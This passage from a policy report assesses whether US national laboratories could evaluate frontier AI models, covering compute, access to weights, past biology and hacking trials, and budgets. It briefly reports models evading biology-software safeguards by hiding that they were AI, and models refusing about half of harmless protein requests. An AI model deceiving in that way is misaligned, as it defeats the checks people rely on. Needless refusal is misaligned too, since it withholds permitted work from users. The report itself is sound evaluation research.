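| Aurora | Argonne | 1.012 | Unclassified science |
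| Lux | Oak Ridge | 0.221 | AI for science, and paying users |

The first three speeds come from TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of the world's supercomputers, and the figure for Lux comes from OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing facility that runs it. China's LineShine leads the ranking with 2.198 exaflops. The three American machines kept second, third and fourth place in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

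This ranking is a poor guide to AI work because it measures double-precision arithmetic, which scientific simulations need. AI models run well on much less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. On a benchmark that mixes levels of precision, Frontier reached 11.4 exaflops and Aurora 11.6, according to DataCentreNews UK. TOP500's *El Capitan retains #1 as JUPITER becomes Europe's first exascale system* (2025) lists El Capitan first on the same benchmark. Lux is 14th in the main ranking, but its chips can theoretically reach 20 exaflops with the 8-bit numbers common in AI.

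El Capitan belongs to the NNSA, so a model test would compete for time with simulations of the nuclear stockpile. The Energy Department has long awarded most of the time on Frontier and Aurora through yearly competitions between research proposals, while laboratory directors allocate a smaller share at their discretion. In its AI strategy, the department also promises researchers "competitive, merit-reviewed access" to new test environments. Competition is a fair way to divide scarce computing time among scientists, but it would not suit a tester who has an unreleased model for 30 days. The strategy allows for national emergencies and priorities, so officials could presumably move an urgent test up the queue.

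Lux has different rules. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reports that Lux opened in November 2026 as the first supercomputer for the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's program to combine the laboratories' computers, AI and research. The Genesis Mission gets half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year. The other half is for paying public and private users and for AMD, the chip company that shared the cost. CAISI could therefore try to buy time, though it would have to work with AMD. Projects can start in any month, and the smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 40 nodes continuously.

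Lux has the same security level as Frontier, which permits export-controlled data but not classified data. It could help test models for deception and on most biology, but not on nuclear topics, which the laboratories have the strongest claim to test.

Los Alamos expects to have two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, fully deployed in 2027 and 2028, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). Oak Ridge is due to get another, Discovery, in 2028, and MeriTalk reports that the department expects it to far exceed Frontier.

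### How they compare with developers' clusters

The TOP500 list includes few of the clusters that developers use. The highest-ranked cluster owned by an American company is Microsoft's Eagle, at 0.561 exaflops. Much of the newest hardware goes into AI data centers that never appear on the list. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) connects this shift to the record low number of new entries.

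The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, and that five American cloud companies held about 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025. The Chinese news article *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports both figures. An H100 performs about two quadrillion 8-bit calculations a second, so Lux is equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s, or less than a tenth of one percent of the world total.

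The Energy Department therefore has no advantage over industry in the amount of AI computing. It could still have enough for testing.

### What it takes to run a finished model

Suppose, purely for illustration, that testers give a model 10,000 tasks and that it processes a million tokens (words or pieces of words) on each. The model has 100 billion active parameters, meaning that it uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. Each active parameter needs about two operations per token:

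10,000 tasks × 1,000,000 tokens × 100 billion parameters × 2 = 2 × 10^21 operations

A computer that achieved 10^18 useful operations a second would finish the test in 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour. That speed is a cautious assumption for a whole supercomputer, since it is 5% of Lux's theoretical maximum and less than a tenth of what Frontier and Aurora achieved on the mixed-precision benchmark. If testers rented 40 of Lux's roughly 500 nodes and ran them at the same 5% of their maximum speed, the test would take about seven hours. The smallest contract would cover more than 600 such tests.

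The sum leaves out several things:

- **Memory.** Many models have far more parameters than they use for any one token, and all of them have to be in memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A Lux node has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory on its chips, so the model would fit, but with limited room for its working notes on each task.
- **Long texts.** As a model works, it refers back to earlier tokens, and the sum ignores this cost. It can be large when a task runs to a million tokens.
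- **Software.** Frontier, El Capitan and Lux use AMD chips, and Aurora uses Intel chips. Engineers may need weeks to make a model run well on them if its developer built it for Nvidia's or Google's chips.
- **Waiting.** A model produces its answer in order. At 50 tokens a second, it would need more than five hours to write a million tokens, however large the computer. An agent that attacks a test network also has to wait for its tools and for the network to respond.

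The half hour therefore measures total work, and the test itself would take longer. Most of these problems, though, call for good engineers and a suitable machine, not an enormous one. Even if testers ran all 10,000 tasks 50 times, the work would take only about 28 hours at the assumed speed.

### Retraining a model and training new ones

Retraining a model, for instance on examples of successful hacking, takes about six operations per parameter per token instead of two. A billion tokens of examples would need 6 × 10^20 operations for the same imagined model, or about ten minutes at 10^18 operations a second. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would fill at least seven Lux nodes. Testers can reduce the memory needed by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

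Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, takes much more computing because the model has to make many attempts. For a hundred rounds, each as large as the 10,000-task test, the attempts alone would take a little over two days on the whole machine. On 40 nodes they would take 29 days, nearly all the time the government has with a covered model under Executive Order 14409. This is probably the best argument for access to a large computer, because without one, careful elicitation might use up all of that time.

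Research on testing methods is another reasonable use. Scientists can train a small model with a hidden fault and check whether their tests detect it. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, or a little over three hours at the assumed speed. Training a frontier model would be much harder, since the 10^26 operations in S. 2938's threshold would take the whole of Lux nearly five months, even at 40% of its theoretical maximum speed.

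### Three ways to reach a model

None of this computing is any use for testing a closed model unless the developer provides access, which may take one of three forms.

| Form of access | Who runs the computers | Can testers enter classified information? | Can testers retrain the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | The developer | No | Only if the developer offers it |
| Classified cloud | Usually a cloud company | Yes, up to the level the cloud is approved for | Only if the agreement allows it |
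| Weights on a government machine | A national laboratory or agency | Yes, if the machine is on a suitable network | It is technically possible, but the agreement may forbid it |

When testers use a model through the developer's interface, the developer's computers do almost all the computation. Testers can start within hours and get the newest version without anyone moving the weights. They need their own computers only for tasks such as running a practice network for the model to attack. But the developer could see the test questions, withdraw access, or supply a slightly different model from the one it plans to release.

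Testers can keep their questions secret by running the model in a classified cloud. The NNSA tested Claude this way, in a Top Secret environment, and did not need the El Capitan supercomputer. Someone still has to install every new model there, and the government depends on both the developer and the cloud company.

Testers have the most control, at least in principle, when they hold the model's weights. They can repeat an old test on exactly the same model, examine its internal workings and keep their test questions secret from the developer. Sharing the weights increases the risk of theft, so a developer may agree to it only for a few models, or well after their release.

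The government can run models with public weights, such as the Chinese ones that CAISI tests, without negotiating with any developer. It cannot sensibly send sensitive questions to a Chinese company's servers, so it needs its own or rented machines, which the laboratories could provide.

### How OpenAI's model reached Venado

Los Alamos has the clearest example of a developer's weights on a laboratory computer. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, for scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia to share. The terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) include safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances and a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security.

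*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) describes an OpenAI representative arriving in May with armed security and the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, in a passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Los Alamos had moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network earlier that year, and it announced in August that o3 was running.

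The arrangement seems to have been almost entirely for using the model rather than testing it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists research on plutonium aging, "effective guardrails against biological threats" and other national security problems. The NNSA's acting head also mentioned analyzing diagnostic data, designing experiments and improving how facilities run. The work on biological guardrails might include some testing of models, but the laboratory does not describe any tests of o3 on Venado. It mentions its assessments of OpenAI's models as earlier, separate projects. OpenAI wrote only that it expected the partnership to lead to broader work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

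Venado is still evidence that a developer will hand over the weights of a leading model if it trusts the security and wants the relationship. But scientists are already using o3 on Venado, and Keating reports that demand was immediately overwhelming, so testers would need reserved time. They would also need permission to remove safeguards or retrain the model, which OpenAI's announcement does not mention.

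The timing is less encouraging, since nearly seven months passed between the agreement and the announcement that o3 was running. Venado's move to the classified network may have caused part of the delay, and a second installation should be quicker. But o3 was already public in April 2025, before the briefcases arrived. Los Alamos would need a much faster routine to test models before release.

### Where secure government computing matters most

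Government machines have the clearest advantage in testing models on nuclear topics, because those tests may involve Restricted Data. A classified cloud can also hold this data if the government approves the cloud for it, but a laboratory machine is better when testers want to combine the model with weapons simulation software or data that cannot leave the laboratory. The same reasoning applies to tests that use undisclosed software flaws, though the NSA may prefer its own computers for those.

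Retraining is another reason for security, because a model trained to help with pathogens or hacking, and without its safeguards, could be more dangerous than anything the developer plans to sell. Even if every test question is unclassified, testers should keep that version on an isolated machine, limit who can copy it, and delete it when they no longer need it.

These jobs do not require El Capitan. Forty modern nodes on a classified network could run large tests within hours if engineers had already prepared the software and testers did not have to share the machine with weapons scientists. A few reserved days on a larger computer would cover the heaviest retraining. It would be harder to agree with each developer on when the weights arrive, what testers may do with them and who pays to guard them.

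## What they have tested in biology, cybersecurity and infrastructure

Outside nuclear weapons, the national laboratories and FFRDC operators have done some useful tests of AI models, but as separate projects rather than a routine service. Most tests covered models already available to the public. RAND has the longest record, though its recent biology studies come from its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which relies partly on philanthropy and is not one of RAND's four FFRDCs.

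### RAND's 2024 trial of attack planning

An early RAND trial tested whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) put researchers into 12 teams of three, who played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and one of two chatbots. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

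Four biologists and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main score was the geometric mean of the biological and security ratings, so a low rating on either pulls the score down more than an ordinary average would. A plan rated 9 and 1 would score 3 instead of 5.

The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and those with a chatbot averaged 3.30. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.64). No plan reached the satisfactory range, and RAND concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023.

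Twelve teams are too few to settle whether the chatbots improved the plans. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the chatbots' effect of about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so they could have improved the plans by most of a point without RAND detecting it. One of the chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the result reflects both what the model knew and how well its safeguards worked. Testers could have separated the two if they had a version without refusals.

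The people on a team seemed to matter more than the chatbot. RAND added a team skilled at jailbreaking, whose plan got the highest score, 5.24. RAND credits the team's diligent reading of scientific papers rather than its access to the model. The score is less reliable than the others because only four experts rated the plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

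Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticized RAND for not naming the models, which makes it hard to compare the results with later ones. Walsh also thought RAND overstated its findings when it announced that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, since the trial covered only planning. This criticism is fair, although RAND warned in the report that models were changing quickly and that it had not measured how far they were from being useful to an attacker.

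### How RAND's later work changed the picture

Two other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey, reached a much more worrying conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that many safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists gain from experience and supposedly cannot put into words. They questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and found that all three gave accurate guidance on a laboratory task relevant to producing dangerous viruses.

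This is good evidence of what the models could describe, but weaker evidence of what a novice could do with the description, because a conversation with a model doesn't test how people perform in a laboratory. The models were also more than a year old when RAND published the paper.

RAND's next studies tested whether AI agents could do some of the work themselves. Brady and colleagues gave eight models a simulated machine that makes DNA, according to the summary in *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026). The models had to design DNA for a harmless fluorescent protein and for part of an influenza virus. Models released before GPT-5 consistently made a small mistake that would have spoiled the product. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro avoided it and reliably passed every check, including expert review.

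The researchers also tested one of the designs for the fluorescent protein, from an agent using OpenAI's o3, in the laboratory. After minor changes to the agent's instructions, the bacteria glowed green. This shows that a model's design can work in practice, at least for a well-known and harmless protein.

Four of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every request about influenza, so they succeeded only with the harmless protein. The safeguards also blocked harmless requests, with o3 and Claude Opus 4 refusing about half of those about that protein. RAND did not seriously try to jailbreak the models and warns against treating the refusals as effective protection.

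*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether seven models could choose and use specialized biology software. Such software usually requires expertise, so an agent that can operate it might remove an obstacle for an attacker. The test had 61 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended form, and every model answered each version three times. Many of the models scored around 80% on questions about what a program does, but all of them did worse when they had to pick a program for a realistic biological project.

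The agents then tried to run two of the programs. They often succeeded, but most did so inconsistently, and many of their failures came from mishandling data rather than from ignorance of biology. RAND did all of this on computers and did not check whether the proteins that the agents designed would function, so the study covers only the early steps of a long process. A related paper, *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), comes closest of these studies to testing deception. It found that several frontier models got past safeguards in such software by hiding or misrepresenting that they were AI systems.

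RAND has also worked on the tests themselves. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, looked for a cheaper way than expert review to grade models' answers and laboratory instructions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used a statistical method from educational testing to identify which questions still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and found that many no longer do. Recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks, so a benchmark's average score could hide the most important progress.

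RAND now treats AI-enabled biological weapons as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), which describes a RAND policy report with nine strategies for reducing that risk. RAND reached a very different conclusion in 2024. Newer models explain part of the change, but RAND also switched from trials of people using chatbots to tests of what models can do alone.

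### Los Alamos's trial with OpenAI

Los Alamos National Laboratory has tested people in a real laboratory. It announced the project with OpenAI on July 10, 2024, and Axios reported it the same day in *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024). The laboratory said the original plan was to see how much GPT-4o helped experts carry out and troubleshoot a safe procedure. OpenAI was particularly interested in the model's vision and voice features.

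The researchers published results 17 months later, but for a different model and different participants. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1. Over about three days, each tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Anyone who failed could try once more.

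| Result | Internet only (5 people) | o1 and the internet (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Finished, and a chemical test confirmed the product | 2 | 3 |

These numbers are too small to show that o1 helped. If it had no effect, a gap as large as the one on the first attempt would still occur about half the time. The researchers call the trial a pilot and acknowledge that it lacked statistical power. They also found the task too easy, since most people could finish it without AI, and staff gave hints to anyone who got stuck. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), which came out five months before the paper, stated more confidently that the findings showed ways AI could improve novices' skills.

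In early sessions with voice and video, ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, and many found the interface distracting. The team switched to o1 and text, which seemed to solve those problems, but o1's answers were often so long that they slowed people down. The paper suggests that developers could limit misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, but it does not report whether OpenAI adopted the idea.

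*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a much larger trial, with 153 participants, conducted outside the national laboratories. As the Los Alamos researchers recommend, it used a series of tasks that few novices could finish. About 5.2% of the people with AI models completed the work (roughly four people), compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (roughly five). The result is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but a trial with so few successes could easily miss a modest effect.

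Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that nobody can run such a trial for every new model, because each trial takes weeks or months. They recommend running one or more large trials to find out where AI helps people, then building quick automated tests for those points. This seems a sensible job for a national laboratory, which has the equipment, safety staff and ethics board that the large trials need. Los Alamos paid for the pilot from its own research funds, and OpenAI contributed technical advice and access to its models, but a bigger trial would probably need a sponsor.

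### Hacking tests at MITRE and RAND

MITRE began work on OCCULT, a framework for testing whether language models can help with cyberattacks, in the spring of 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presented the framework in February 2025 with three sample benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was the first to answer more than 90% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of attackers' methods. MITRE also had models from Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral families act as attackers in CyberLayer, its simulated computer network, where they did markedly better than earlier models.

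With the framework in place, MITRE tested R1, a leading model, only about a month after DeepSeek released it. It did not need an agreement because anyone could download the weights. The high score is less alarming than it sounds because a model can describe what attackers do without being able to do it. The simulated network better tests whether a model can carry out an attack.

A foreign government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, commissioned RAND's largest cybersecurity trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges and randomly chose half to have access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

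AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, but most estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half the people with AI access had a model refuse a request, so RAND was again testing the safeguards as well as the models' abilities.

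RAND published these results on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the situation had changed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was given the same challenges using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, with simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. Model fees for the whole set were less than $20. Human participants had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours.

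The results are compatible because people using a 2025 chatbot have to carry out the attack themselves, while an agent does it for them. RAND changed both the models and the way people used them, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Anyone who relied on the May report to judge what a novice could do that summer would still have been badly misled.

This is probably the best evidence in the record for standing capacity. RAND needed months to build the challenges and test people on them, but could then repeat them cheaply with newer models. The $20 figure excludes staff time, and the practice targets had no defenders trying to stop the attack. RAND thinks future tests will need defenders, which would make them more expensive.

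### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

Oak Ridge's center mainly studies attacks on AI systems, such as feeding a model altered data so that it makes a mistake. Testing whether a model can help someone attack other targets is a separate problem. The two overlap because a jailbreak is an attack on a model that may also give the attacker access to its dangerous abilities. But how easily a model can be fooled doesn't determine how dangerous it is, and a robust model may still be very good at hacking.

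The center uses a tool called Lantern to evaluate attacks on AI and was preparing another, Photon, to assess large numbers of models, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. Its partners include the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Edmon Begoli, the center's director, said that people need months to assess a system that an agency may want to deploy within one month, and that the center hopes to speed up assessments with automated tools and Oak Ridge's supercomputers.

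That is the right problem to work on, since CAISI and the NSA face similar deadlines. But the article names no model that the center has tested and reports no findings, so it is evidence that the center has tools and customers, but not that it has a track record with frontier models.

### Livermore's testbeds for the power grid

Lawrence Livermore has built two testbeds with the Energy Department's cybersecurity office. They launched one of them, Mjölnir, in April 2026 to test AI models that help run or plan the electricity system. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), a user uploads a model and chooses from a range of attacks. The platform then measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how well it copes when something fails. Users can run the same attacks on different models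 to see which is the most robust and by how much.

Suppose a utility is choosing between two programs that forecast electricity demand. On ordinary data, the first is wrong by 2% on average and the second by 3%. When an attacker slightly alters the weather readings, the first program's error rises to 15% and the second's to 4%. A utility that compared them only on ordinary data would buy the first, even though it is more vulnerable to this attack.

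Stormbreaker, which followed in July, is closer to frontier testing because it covers language models and agents. It places them in power systems and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways of using it:

- In "configuration transfer", testers change one or more parts of the setup, such as the agent's instructions or tools, and measure the effect. If an agent misses an intruder until testers give it a program for searching records, they learn that the missing tool was holding it back.
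- In "limit discovery", testers make a task progressively harder until the model fails. They might start with one poorly protected computer and work up to a large network with several layers of security.

Both methods suit testing frontier models. Changing the setup is a systematic form of elicitation, and finding where a model fails lets officials compare a new model with last year's even after both can pass the easier tasks. Operators can use Stormbreaker to study both attacks and defense.

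The department designed the testbeds mainly for utilities, grid operators and their technology suppliers, although other organizations can ask to take part. In its announcements, the department names no models, gives no results and does not mention access to models before release. A developer would hesitate to upload the weights of its best model to Mjölnir. Stormbreaker could be very useful if CAISI or the NSA arranged for it to have access to an unreleased model.

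### MITRE's assurance laboratory

MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in Virginia in 2024 to help federal agencies find risks in systems that use AI. According to FedScoop's *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks*, the lab's methods include simulations, red-teaming and experiments with human users. The amount of checking depends on the consequences of a mistake, so an air traffic control system would need far more than a program that recommends films.

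By the time of the launch, MITRE had produced a general procedure called the AI Assurance Process, which fits with existing standards for products such as medical devices and machinery. It had also advised the Federal Aviation Administration on how an aircraft software standard might change to cover machine learning. The article describes these talks as exploratory and does not report that the agency changed the standard.

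A MITRE employee told FedScoop that, with the new laboratory, MITRE would now provide this work "as a service". Its design is closer to a service than that of any other work in this area, but the customers are agencies that want to use AI safely in a particular job.

### Projects or a service

A routine service would test each important new model, preferably before release, and give the results to someone who could act on them. None of the studies above appears to have tested a model before release. Some would also be easier than others to repeat on the next model.

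| Study | Were the models at the frontier? | Could testers repeat it quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Unclear, because RAND did not name them | No, the teams needed seven weeks |
| Brent and McKelvey | In 2024, but not by publication | Partly, but experts must judge the answers |
| Brady and colleagues | The newest ones were at or near it | Yes, apart from the laboratory work |
| Lee and colleagues | RAND describes them as frontier models | Yes |
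| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Not by publication | No |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 was close to it | Yes |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Several were when the trial began | Not with human participants |
| Sperisen and colleagues | They were close to it among public models | Yes |

The published accounts do not describe a developer delaying a release or adding a safeguard because of these results. Developers might have done so privately, and a national laboratory could have tested an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. By contrast, CAISI is known to have tested unreleased models, and developers use outside biology tests such as *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) and cite the results in their system cards. The NNSA's nuclear work with Anthropic, which led to a working classifier, remains the strongest example of a government laboratory system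 influencing a developer's safeguards.

Some of this work could become routine without much new research. RAND could run its hacking challenges and biology software tests on each major model, MITRE could do the same with OCCULT, and Livermore could add Stormbreaker's tests of power systems. All three would need regular funding, earlier access to models, and harder tasks as the old ones stopped being informative. Trials with human volunteers would have to stay occasional, because a developer may release several models in the time one trial takes.

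## Whether model testing fits their missions

Testing models' nuclear knowledge fits the NNSA's mission, and the agency has asked Congress for money to do it. Other testing fits less well, because the Energy Department pays its laboratories mainly to maintain weapons and do science, and its largest AI program uses AI rather than checking it for dangers. A laboratory can test models for another agency, but that work usually ends when that agency stops paying.

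### What the laboratories are paid to do

The Department of Energy requested $53.9 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $32.8 billion for the NNSA, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Brief*. About $27.4 billion of the NNSA's share is for weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The Office of Science, which oversees ten of the other laboratories, exists to produce discoveries and build scientific tools. The department's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposes cutting the office's budget by $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion.

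The request would therefore affect the laboratories very differently. These figures come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) and cover only the department's own funding.

| National laboratory | FY 2026 | FY 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $5.13 billion | $6.75 billion | +32% |
| Sandia | $3.21 billion | $3.98 billion | +24% |
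| Lawrence Livermore | $2.65 billion | $3.20 billion | +21% |
| Oak Ridge | $2.21 billion | $1.86 billion | −16% |
| Argonne | $0.91 billion | $0.75 billion | −17% |
| Pacific Northwest | $0.78 billion | $0.62 billion | −20% |

More money for the weapons laboratories would not necessarily help with testing AI. Most of it is for warheads and the factories that make them, so the physicists who could grade AI models on nuclear topics may have less time to do so. The science laboratories would have more reason to look for outside work.

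### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. It gives researchers AI models, scientific data and computing time, and directs them toward 33 "challenges" in subjects such as energy, health and space. *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026) counts 297 projects at 369 institutions in the first year.

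The Department of Energy chose the first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July. National laboratories lead 87, universities 168, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build and run nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, on subjects including fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, for work on subjects including enzyme design, geothermal energy and particle accelerators, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

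Little or none of this seems to be for testing whether models are dangerous. The projects the department has publicized use AI to answer scientific or engineering questions. Some teams will have to check whether a model gets the science right, which is useful practice. But a team that wants a model to design a better enzyme has no particular reason to find out whether it could also design a toxin.

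The Genesis Mission's cost is hard to determine. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). But *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank IFP, says most of the money for work on the challenges comes from the department's regular budget, including existing Office of Science efforts, or from the laboratories' discretionary research funds. A 2025 law added $150 million for civilian research and $115 million for the NNSA. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the undersecretary who directs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

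Congress has shown more support for the Genesis mission than for its proposed budget. A House committee expressed support but asked for more detail on costs, according to AGU (2026), a scientific society. Wilkinson reports that both chambers rejected the administration's request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office, which would have supported the mission. A Senate draft would instead allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The department is currently operating on stopgap funding that expires on December 11. A small testing program could easily have more trouble getting a budget than Genesis, which is one of the president's favorite science programs.

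### The money for evaluating models

The clearest commitment to testing is in the NNSA's nonproliferation budget. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists among the agency's priorities developing and keeping experts who can provide "timely evaluations" of what frontier models know about nuclear and radiological threats. The program in charge, Nuclear Threat Science, also studies improvised bombs, stolen weapons and the risks of new reactors. Its budget would rise from $148.0 million to $200.1 million, then grow about 2% a year through 2031. Standing capacity needs this kind of long-term plan, although Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

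The program's budget table has no separate line for AI evaluation. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which adds up AI spending across the department, gives a rough upper limit of $52.4 million. That figure covers all AI work in the nonproliferation account, including the use of AI to detect foreign weapons programs. Part of the money would pay for applying a "repeatable evaluation and reporting framework" to how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability. The NNSA therefore seems to want regular testing rather than another one-time project like its pilot with Anthropic, though it is unclear how many models it would test each year.

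Other parts of the department have less to offer. The Office of Science funds research on benchmarking and verifying AI, but mainly so that scientists can rely on it. AI spending at the cybersecurity office, which runs Livermore's testbeds for the power grid, would fall from $33.5 million in fiscal year 2025 to $17.8 million. Excluding the $1.2 billion office that Congress rejected, the department's total AI request is $769 million, about 13% less than it received for 2026.

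The Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a wider effort to develop adversarial tests for chemical, biological and nuclear threats and for cyberattacks on the grid. These are reasonable subjects for the department's laboratories, but only the nuclear work has an obvious place in the budget.

### How a laboratory works for another agency

Another agency, such as CAISI, would probably have to pay for most tests of biology, deception and general hacking ability. Laboratories do a lot of outside work, which the department calls Strategic Partnership Projects. Sandia in particular does much of its work for the Defense Department and other agencies. The usual process has four steps:

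1. The two agencies sign an interagency agreement. Many of these rely on the Economy Act, which lets one agency buy services from another if a company could not provide them as conveniently or cheaply.
2. The Energy Department, as the laboratory's sponsor, decides whether to approve the work. Besides meeting the general rules for FFRDCs, the work must not interfere with the department's own programs or leave the department with later costs.
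3. The customer provides the money before the work starts. It pays the full cost, including a share of the laboratory's buildings, security and administration, and usually a 3% federal charge as well.
4. The laboratory does the work and stops when the money runs out, unless the customer extends the agreement.

Taxpayers have already paid for the laboratories' buildings, but CAISI would still have to pay to use their staff. For illustration, if each full-time tester at a laboratory cost $450,000 a year, including overhead, ten would cost CAISI $4.5 million a year, plus a charge of $135,000.

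CAISI would also have to find the money every year. If Congress passed a stopgap budget in October, CAISI could probably continue an existing project but might not be able to start a new one. If CAISI's next budget were smaller, the laboratory would move the testers to other projects, and the same people might not be available a year later. Under the condition about interference, a weapons program with an urgent problem can also take priority over a paying customer.

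Congress has already solved the last problem for the Department of Homeland Security. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 directs the national laboratories to perform the department's work on an equal basis with their other missions. A similar provision for CAISI would be short and cost almost nothing, but CAISI would still need funding for the work.

### Mission creep and close supervision

"Mission creep" is the gradual spread of an FFRDC into work beyond its original purpose. Companies that sell services to the government have long complained about it, because an FFRDC can get work from its sponsor without competing. Congress has limited the growth of the Defense Department's centers since the 1990s, and the cap on staff-years that would apply to Liu's proposal comes from those limits.

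The national laboratories faced similar criticism after the Cold War, as they looked for new work. In 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, advised them to concentrate on their traditional missions rather than try to make American industry more competitive. The law limiting the NNSA's AI spending to nuclear security is a more recent restriction of this kind.

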